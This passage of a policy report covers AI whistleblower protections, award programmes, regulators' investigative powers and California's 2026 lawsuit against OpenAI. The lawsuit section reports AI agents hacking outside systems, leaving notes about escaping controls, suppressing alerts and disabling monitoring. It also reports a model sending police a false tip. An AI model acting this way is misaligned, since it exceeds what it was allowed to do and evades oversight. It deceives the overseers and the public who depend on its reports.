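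Such a policy becomes a problem if managers enforce it only against critics. Safety researchers who raise concerns also tend to talk to outside safety organisations, so they have more opportunities to break the rules and more reason to fear retaliation. Outsiders would see critics leave after contact with METR and Redwood whether OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious breach or used a minor one as an excuse.

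The law may not resolve this. METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI's management, so section 1102.5, SB 53 and the proposed federal act would not protect a conversation with METR as a report, even one that revealed no secrets. The researchers' better argument would be that OpenAI dismissed them for concerns they had raised internally. They would have to show that those concerns met the legal tests, for instance that they involved a breach of the law or a catastrophic risk.

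### What would settle the dispute

An investigator with access to OpenAI's files could learn a lot from five records:

| Record | Would suggest retaliation | Would suggest a genuine breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for contact with METR and Redwood | Vague, or written afterwards | Clear, and known to the three beforehand |
| Material they shared | Harmless, or approved by a manager | Secret, and outside what their work required |
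| Start of the investigation | Soon after a complaint, by order of someone it criticised | A security alert or a report unrelated to their concerns |
| Similar cases | Others did the same and kept their jobs | The company dismissed people who had raised no concerns |
| Reasons for the decision | None recorded, or changed later | Specific, and written before the dismissals |

An investigator trying to determine whether a dismissal was retaliation may learn the most from how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. Suppose a company finds that 40 employees sent disappearing messages to outside researchers. Ten of the 40 are known critics of the company, and it dismisses three people, all of them critics. If it had chosen the three at random from the 40, the chance that all would be critics is about 1%. The investigator would still have to check whether those three had shared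 more sensitive material than the others.

If the messages disappeared and nobody kept a copy, OpenAI may be unable to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers may be unable to prove that it was harmless. People often use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so their use is weak evidence of a leak. But a company could reasonably require staff to discuss confidential work in a channel that keeps records, provided that it exempts reports to regulators and lawyers.

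OpenAI could let an independent investigator compare these records without publishing any secrets. The three researchers have asked for specific allegations, so protecting their privacy is a poor reason to withhold the allegations from them. In future, a company could give staff written approval for each outside contact and require managers to record their reasons before dismissing anyone. If the company gave an outsider a digital fingerprint of that record the same day, it couldn't secretly rewrite the reasons after the employee complained.

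## Paying employees who report

Protection from retaliation can at best put an employee back where she was before she reported. Some American laws go further and pay her an award, usually a share of the penalty her report led to. Congress has tried two main approaches. The SEC brings the case itself and pays the whistleblower if it wins. Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower herself sues a company that has cheated the government and receives part of what the government recovers.

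### Reporting to the SEC for an award

Congress set up the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It works like this:

1. The whistleblower sends the SEC original information about a securities violation, before the authorities ask her about the subject.
2. If her information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice, and she has 90 days to claim an award.
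3. SEC staff recommend an amount or a refusal, which she can contest before the commissioners decide.
4. The SEC pays her 10% to 30% of the money collected. The payment comes from a fund that violators' penalties finance.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency sets a whistleblower's share. The SEC normally pays 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower. For larger awards, it pays more to people whose information mattered most, who helped the investigators or who used their company's internal reporting channel. It pays less to those who delayed, took part in the violation or interfered with the internal channel.

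An employee can report anonymously if a lawyer submits the information for her. The SEC has to learn her name before it pays her, but it keeps the name out of its published decision. A company may therefore pay a large fine without finding out who reported it, although it might guess if the team is small.

Companies feared that awards would tempt staff to bypass internal channels, so the SEC added a grace period. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the date she reported internally, so a colleague who went straight to the agency in the meantime doesn't count as reporting first. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for those too.

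Directors, compliance staff and internal auditors usually can't collect awards for reporting what they learn in those jobs, because the company relies on them to deal with it. They can in some cases, such as when 120 days have passed since they told the company's leaders. An AI law that copied this exclusion might deny awards to the staff who assess catastrophic risks, the same people SB 53 protects.

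### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were defrauding the Union army. Lawyers call a whistleblower's suit under the act a *qui tam* suit. It has four stages:

1. The whistleblower files a complaint that the court keeps secret from the defendant, and gives the Justice Department her evidence.
2. The department has 60 days to investigate, but judges often extend this, sometimes by years.
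3. The department takes over the case or declines it. If it declines, she can continue with her own lawyers.
4. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower typically receives 15% to 25% if the department took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it didn't.

Her name usually becomes public when the secrecy ends, so this route offers less anonymity than the SEC's.

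Senator Jacob Howard, who sponsored the 1863 act, expected some of these whistleblowers to be accomplices and called the approach "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". Accomplices often have the best evidence, but paying them can look like rewarding the offence. Under the act, a court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone criminally convicted for it gets nothing. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

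The most famous payment to an accomplice is the $104 million that the US tax authority gave the banker Bradley Birkenfeld in 2012. He had gone to prison for helping a client hide money, but he had also exposed the Swiss bank UBS, which paid $780 million to settle its case. In the split training run, a sensible rule would pay the engineer who followed instructions to leave the field blank, perhaps at a reduced rate, and exclude the manager who gave them.

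The engineer could not use the False Claims Act to report that run, because the company lied to a regulator without claiming public money. The SEC could pay her only if the company, whether private or listed, had also misled investors. A developer that sold models to federal agencies and lied about the security its contract required would be a better target for a private suit under the Act. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions continuing cases against contractors who knowingly broke cybersecurity requirements.

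Private suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they violate the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) reports that an appeals court overturned this ruling on 1 September 2026 but left the judge to decide whether the suits take away the president's powers. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that two other appeals courts are considering similar cases, and that three Supreme Court justices described the objections as substantial in 2023. An agency that brings its own cases and pays for tips avoids this dispute, so the SEC's model would be safer for an AI law.

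### How much the two programmes pay

Awards vary greatly from year to year. The SEC figures in the table come from *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (National Law Review), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The figures for private suits come from the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

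| Fiscal year | Tips to the SEC | SEC awards | People the SEC paid | Average SEC award | New private suits | Awards in private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million | 712 | $486 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 980 | $479 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 1,297 | $330 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | Not yet published | Not yet published |

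The SEC's whistleblower award total for 2025 was its lowest since 2017, and the agency then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Payments recovered later that year, but Wang calculated that by 10 August three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Because awards vary this much, an employee can't use the average to predict what she would get.

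Future awards may shrink again because they depend on penalties. The SEC ordered $1.1 billion in monetary relief in fiscal 2026, down from $4.9 billion in 2023, according to the National Law Review.

Awards in private suits fell by 31% in 2025, although settlements and judgments in those suits doubled to $5.3 billion. Whistleblowers' share of the total dropped from 18% to 6%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the government has become less generous, since it pays awards only on money it has collected. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the record total includes judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Whistleblowers in those cases may be paid years later or not at all.

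### Whether money brings more reports

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The employees' share was 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare whistleblowers can often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills.

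The gap suggests that money matters, but healthcare differs in other ways too. For example, false bills leave paperwork that many employees can read. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so it can't show how many of those an award would have exposed.

Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied spending after successful whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the type of care at issue in each suit with spending on a weighted mix of similar care that the suit didn't affect. Settlements of about $1.9 billion were followed by savings of nearly $19 billion, as other providers also stopped billing for the disputed care. He chose large, successful cases, so the average suit probably saves less. Medicare also has a record of every bill, while a regulator trying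 to measure a drop in hidden training runs would have no comparable record.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared False Claims Act suits under stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives brought more suits, but the government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. Critics worry that awards attract baseless claims, but if the extra suits had been mostly baseless, those shares should have fallen.

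There is less evidence on whether awards weaken internal reporting. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought successful suits against drug companies. Of the 22 insiders among them, 18 had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. The sample is small and has no comparison group without awards, but it doesn't suggest that the chance of an award led most people to go to a lawyer instead of reporting internally.

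All 26 also denied that the money had motivated them. People have good reason to say that, but the denials bear on another objection, that payment displaces conscience. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, found that rewards made participants more likely to report and did little to weaken their wish for social approval. But Feldman and Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), which used surveys with hypothetical cases, found that money helped most when people didn't find the misconduct especially offensive, and could be useless or counterproductive when they did. Staff who think their employer is endangering the public may therefore respond less to an award than to a promise that reporting won't ruin them.

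### How large an award should be

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) weighs two effects of raising the award. The award has to make up for what whistleblowers expect to lose, or people with true information will stay silent. But a larger award also makes inventing a violation more tempting. The state should therefore pay more when whistleblowers stand to lose a lot, and less when false reports are easy to make.

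Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, consider people who report to ease their conscience, to protect the public or to hurt their employer. The best policy depends on which motive is most common, but in general it is neither to set the highest possible penalty nor to pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. If most whistleblowers wanted revenge, for instance, a regulator that did both would let them do their employers great damage over trivial breaches.

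Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. Whistleblowers' lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that AI is causing a surge of tips, though they think some of these tips may turn into strong cases.

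The SEC pays for a tip only after winning a case, so it seldom spends award money on bad tips, though they still waste its time. An AI regulator should likewise pay only for reports it has confirmed with evidence the reporter couldn't have created. An engineer with access to the job log, for example, could insert a false link between two jobs and then report it for an award. If the company had deposited the log's fingerprint with an outsider before she made the change, the regulator would catch her because the altered log wouldn't match it. The regulator could also check her report against electricity records or a colleague's separate account.

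### An example with equity at stake

The Senate committee that drafted Dodd-Frank justified large awards for whistleblowers by citing the risk of "career suicide" (quoted in Wang). At an AI developer, an employee who reports may also lose shares worth more than her salary.

Suppose that SB 53 paid awards, which it doesn't, and that it paid 30%, the SEC's highest rate. Its maximum penalty of $1 million would then give at most $300,000. An engineer holds $2 million in shares that she would have a 60% chance of losing if she reported, in line with the rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's cases. Her report has a 30% chance of leading to a penalty. So

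expected award = 0.3 × $300,000 = $90,000

expected loss = 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $1.2 million.

She would expect to lose over 13 times what she gained. To break even, she would need a penalty P such that 0.3 × 0.3 × P = $1.2 million, or about $13.3 million. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 million |
| The award is 10% of the penalty | $40 million |
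| Better records double the chance of a penalty to 60% | $6.7 million |
| Anonymity cuts the chance of losing the shares to 10% | $2.2 million |
| Better records and anonymity together | $1.1 million |

With both better records and anonymity, the penalty she needs is barely above SB 53's maximum. A state that keeps its fines low would therefore help whistleblowers more by keeping them anonymous and improving the records than by offering them a percentage of the fine.

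The calculation leaves out conscience. If the engineer would give up $800,000 to do what she thinks is right, the award has to cover only the other $400,000, and a penalty of $4.4 million is enough. It also leaves out caution, which raises the penalty needed. Few people would accept a 60% chance of losing $2 million in return for a 30% chance of an award that might take years to arrive.

### Alternatives to a share of a small fine

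Raising the penalties is the simplest change. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so the maximum penalty would pass $13.3 million after 14 days. The bill doesn't offer awards, but if a law combined daily penalties with a 30% share for the whistleblower, each day she delayed reporting could add $300,000 to her award, which would give her a reason to wait while the danger grew.

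The SEC discourages delay by paying less to people who wait to report, as it did in eight cases in fiscal 2025. Under the False Claims Act, generally only the first person to file a particular claim can collect. A first-to-file rule would also help when colleagues are each waiting for somebody else to report. If 20 people know about a hidden training run and only the first to report it can collect, each has a reason to hurry.

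A fixed award doesn't depend on the fine. In the example, the engineer would break even with $4 million for a confirmed report, since 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million. The regulator could reduce the award for each week she delayed without good reason. It could also pay for a report about a smaller frontier developer, which faces no civil penalty under SB 53, so a 30% share of the fine would be worth nothing. But $4 million is a lot of public money for a breach that carries a fine of at most $1 million. Legislators might find it easier to raise the fine.

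A compensation fund would pay only people who had suffered a loss. If the engineer lost her shares after making a reasonable report, the fund would replace them, whether or not the state fined her employer. With a fixed award, she could lose $2 million and get nothing if investigators failed to confirm her report. A levy on large developers could finance the fund, which could value private companies' shares at their latest sale price. The fund would have to decide whether retaliation had taken place, which can be hard, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. It would also need the power to reclaim money from anyone who had knowingly lied.

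Legal-defence funds cost less still. They pay for a lawyer before an employee reports, when she needs to know which documents she may copy, and again if her employer dismisses or sues her. A charity can run one without a new law. A fund won't replace $2 million in shares, but it may make anonymous reporting possible for people who couldn't otherwise afford the lawyer that the SEC's rules require.

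I would combine a compensation fund with legal help first, and add fixed awards only if staff still stayed silent.

### Awards for reporting chip smuggling

None of the AI laws in California, New York or the European Union provides awards for whistleblowers, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect them without paying them. The EU could afford large awards, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, but the EU's whistleblower directive offers only protection.

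The main American proposal for AI-related whistleblower awards concerns chip exports. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. It would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, an award programme like the SEC's. Whistleblowers who reported illegal exports of advanced AI chips could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

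A percentage makes more sense for export violations than under SB 53, because export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over shipments to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the proposed rates, a whistleblower in a chip case of that size could receive $30 million to $90 million. Inspectors can often confirm a report by checking whether the chips are where the exporter claims. Warehouse staff who had seen dummy servers, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, could tell inspectors which building to visit.

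Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Even if it passed, an engineer who reported that her employer had hidden a training run on legally bought chips would receive nothing, because the bill covers illegal chip exports.

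## From a report to an investigation and a penalty

An engineer who reports her employer to a regulator has only started the process. Officials still have to decide whether she is credible, stop the company from deleting the evidence, obtain it and prove a violation. If they lack the staff or the legal powers to do this, the chance that a violation leads to a penalty (q) stays low however many employees come forward.

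### Sorting reports and saving the evidence

Suppose the engineer reports the split training run to California's attorney general, with the two job numbers and the hash of the shared weights file. The official who opens her message must understand that the shared hash links the second job to the first. An official without technical knowledge might file it with complaints about chatbots, so the office needs technical staff from the first day. It also needs a secure way to ask her follow-up questions, and it should keep her name and the company's secrets from officials who don't need them.

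Some reports will be false, and AI models may have written some of them. Platkin LLP cites a news report that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A fluent, detailed message is therefore weak evidence of an inside source. Officials can learn more by asking the sender for a fact they can check, such as a job number.

If the report seems credible, the office should tell the company to preserve its records before asking questions that reveal its suspicions. A demand covering every large job that quarter, not just the two reported, also helps hide who reported them.

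Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the attorneys general were worried about notes that an agent had left for its future versions, including some about escaping OpenAI's controls. Software might delete such notes automatically, so a demand has to arrive quickly. A company that deletes records after receiving a demand will find it harder to claim that it did so by accident, even though the demand isn't a court order.

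### How records make reports cheaper to handle

The office can then compare the report with the company's declarations, deposited fingerprints, cloud invoices and electricity bills. A mismatch between these records makes the report more credible, but honest companies also make clerical errors. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 5% of reports are true and serious. The records show a mismatch in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. Out of 200 reports, the office would get:

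| | True and serious | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the records | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| No mismatch | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The probability that a report with a mismatch is true and serious is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

Without a mismatch, the probability falls to about 1%.

If a full investigation takes 400 hours, investigating all 200 reports takes 80,000 hours, or 8,000 for each of the ten serious violations found. If the office first spends ten hours comparing each report with the records and then investigates only the 27 mismatches, it needs 12,800 hours, or 1,600 per violation found. It misses two of the ten, but it can keep those files and reopen them if a second employee reports the same thing.

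A second mismatch, in a record that another organisation keeps, would raise the probability from 30% to about 77% if the second check were equally reliable and its errors were unrelated to those in the first. However, a company that falsifies its records well can make the check almost useless. If only 20% of true reports produced a mismatch, a mismatch would raise the probability from 5% to less than 10%.

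### Who has the powers and the staff

Investigators looking into the split run would demand the lineage records for the quarter and any messages about dividing the work. They would interview the engineers separately and let them bring lawyers who don't work for the company. They would then have to establish that both jobs trained the same model, that their combined compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that the company had neglected the resulting duties.

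No authority in California can do all of this alone.

| | California's attorney general | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it receives | Reports from employees and the public | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, model reports, and reports from employees |
| Power to demand documents | Subpoenas, which a court can enforce, and discovery during a lawsuit | None under SB 53 | Yes, with fines for refusing or giving misleading answers |
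| Power to test a model | Only with the company's consent or a court order | None under SB 53 | Yes, including access to source code |
| Penalties | Has to ask a court | None | The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. The Office of Emergency Services may hold an incident report that would help the attorney general, but only the attorney general can sue over it, so the two offices need to share information. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can impose a fine without suing first, though the company can challenge it in court.

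The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the most capable models. Eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta put their names to California's complaint against OpenAI. These lawyers need engineers to tell them which records to request and whether the answers make sense.

Regulators and AI companies compete for the same experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. One of its contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

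### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of the month, he subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents caused by its operations and models, as he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

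In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without permission.
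- **Public nuisance.** OpenAI's testing allegedly endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and this harm outweighs any social value of unsafe tests.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The company also allegedly broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

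#### The 80 incidents

The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some cases may have been minor, but the state can't tell how many without a description of each, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

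#### What OpenAI handed over

California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to the agent that accessed an Australian government health portal in June.

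Both accounts of the subpoena could be true, since a company can give many briefings and few documents. Briefings help officials understand an incident, but investigators need the logs and messages to check what the company tells them. OpenAI may have good reasons to redact some of these records, for example to hide an unfixed security weakness. With a numbered incident register, the two sides could have argued over specific redactions in about 80 entries instead of over whether OpenAI had disclosed enough.

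The logs may be incomplete too. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Investigators should also ask for records from systems the agents couldn't reach.

#### Staff who raised concerns

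NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former staff about a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". The warning shows what some insiders fear, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law or silenced anyone.

Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Employees could tell investigators which documents exist, and so which ones OpenAI has left out. Some may hesitate after the October dismissals, even though California law protects such reports.

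#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its willingness to work with the attorney general.

Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have, but a similar failure at a competitor wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may not remain the only defendant.

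The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had defended the lawsuit in his newsletter. No court had ruled on the claims by then, and a ruling was still some time away because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge in the case could order better monitoring and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes, though, that the public may learn less if the parties settle before trial. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry, but its investigations can take years.

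### Why the state sued under older laws

Neither of California's claims is under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. One likely reason is that the Office of Emergency Services had already concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. If Bonta had sued OpenAI for failing to report it, the company could have cited that conclusion in its defence.

The state alleges that OpenAI broke internal policies, but to use SB 53 it would have to show that those policies were part of the company's published framework. To prove a breach of SB 53's ban on false statements, the state would have to address the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the unfair competition law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, whether or not OpenAI meant it to.

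The remedies also differ. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but doesn't provide for a court order changing how a company tests its models. The unfair competition law allows such orders, but caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500).

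The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading message to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties under this law and a related advertising law against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and there were more than 200,000 violations.

The nuisance claim looks less certain. California courts have held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. But OpenAI could argue that running software tests it meant to keep isolated is very different from selling paint for people's homes.

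SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful under the unfair competition law. The state may also have a contract to rely on. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI made binding security commitments in 2025, when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring. The commitments include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. If the committee kept minutes, they might show what it knew about the tests.

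OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

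### Outside checkers who don't wait for a report

Investigations usually start after someone reports a problem. Regular outside checks can find problems earlier, but their value depends on who chooses the checker, which records the checker sees and whether the checker may speak about them.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. The yearly audits begin in January 2028. If Illinois follows the usual practice in financial auditing, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor could check whether the company ran the tests in its framework, but would need access to the compute records to detect an undeclared training run. How much the public learns would depend on what the company may redact.

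AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state registry where AI auditors would have to enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. The registry would help companies and the public identify qualified auditors, but companies would still choose among them, and enrolment alone wouldn't entitle an auditor to see a company's records or publish what it found. Newsom's September order went further by asking for ways to require outside evaluators at AI companies. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, include continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

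In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NPR notes that the accord is nonbinding. Each company can therefore decide whom to appoint, what to show them and what they may publish, unless a law or contract limits its choice.

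**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The companies choose the evaluators and negotiate what they may see and disclose. Under the terms of its short investigation at OpenAI, METR could publish criticism but could not assess the company's safeguards. Embedded evaluators will probably see more than visitors do, but they may soften their findings to keep their access. Employees also need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, so that they don't lose their jobs for answering honestly.

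A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose their auditors leads to more false reports and more pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but an auditor can count chips or compare a job log with an electricity bill in much the same way.

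US securities law offers a model for letting auditors report violations to a regulator. If an auditor finds a significant illegal act and management fails to deal with it, the auditor must tell the company's board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must. An AI law could similarly require auditors to report suspected violations to the regulator, and could also void any contract that prevents them from doing so. The regulator could assign auditors at random from a public registry and pay them from a levy on developers, so that an auditor who reported a hidden training run wouldn't lose its next contract.
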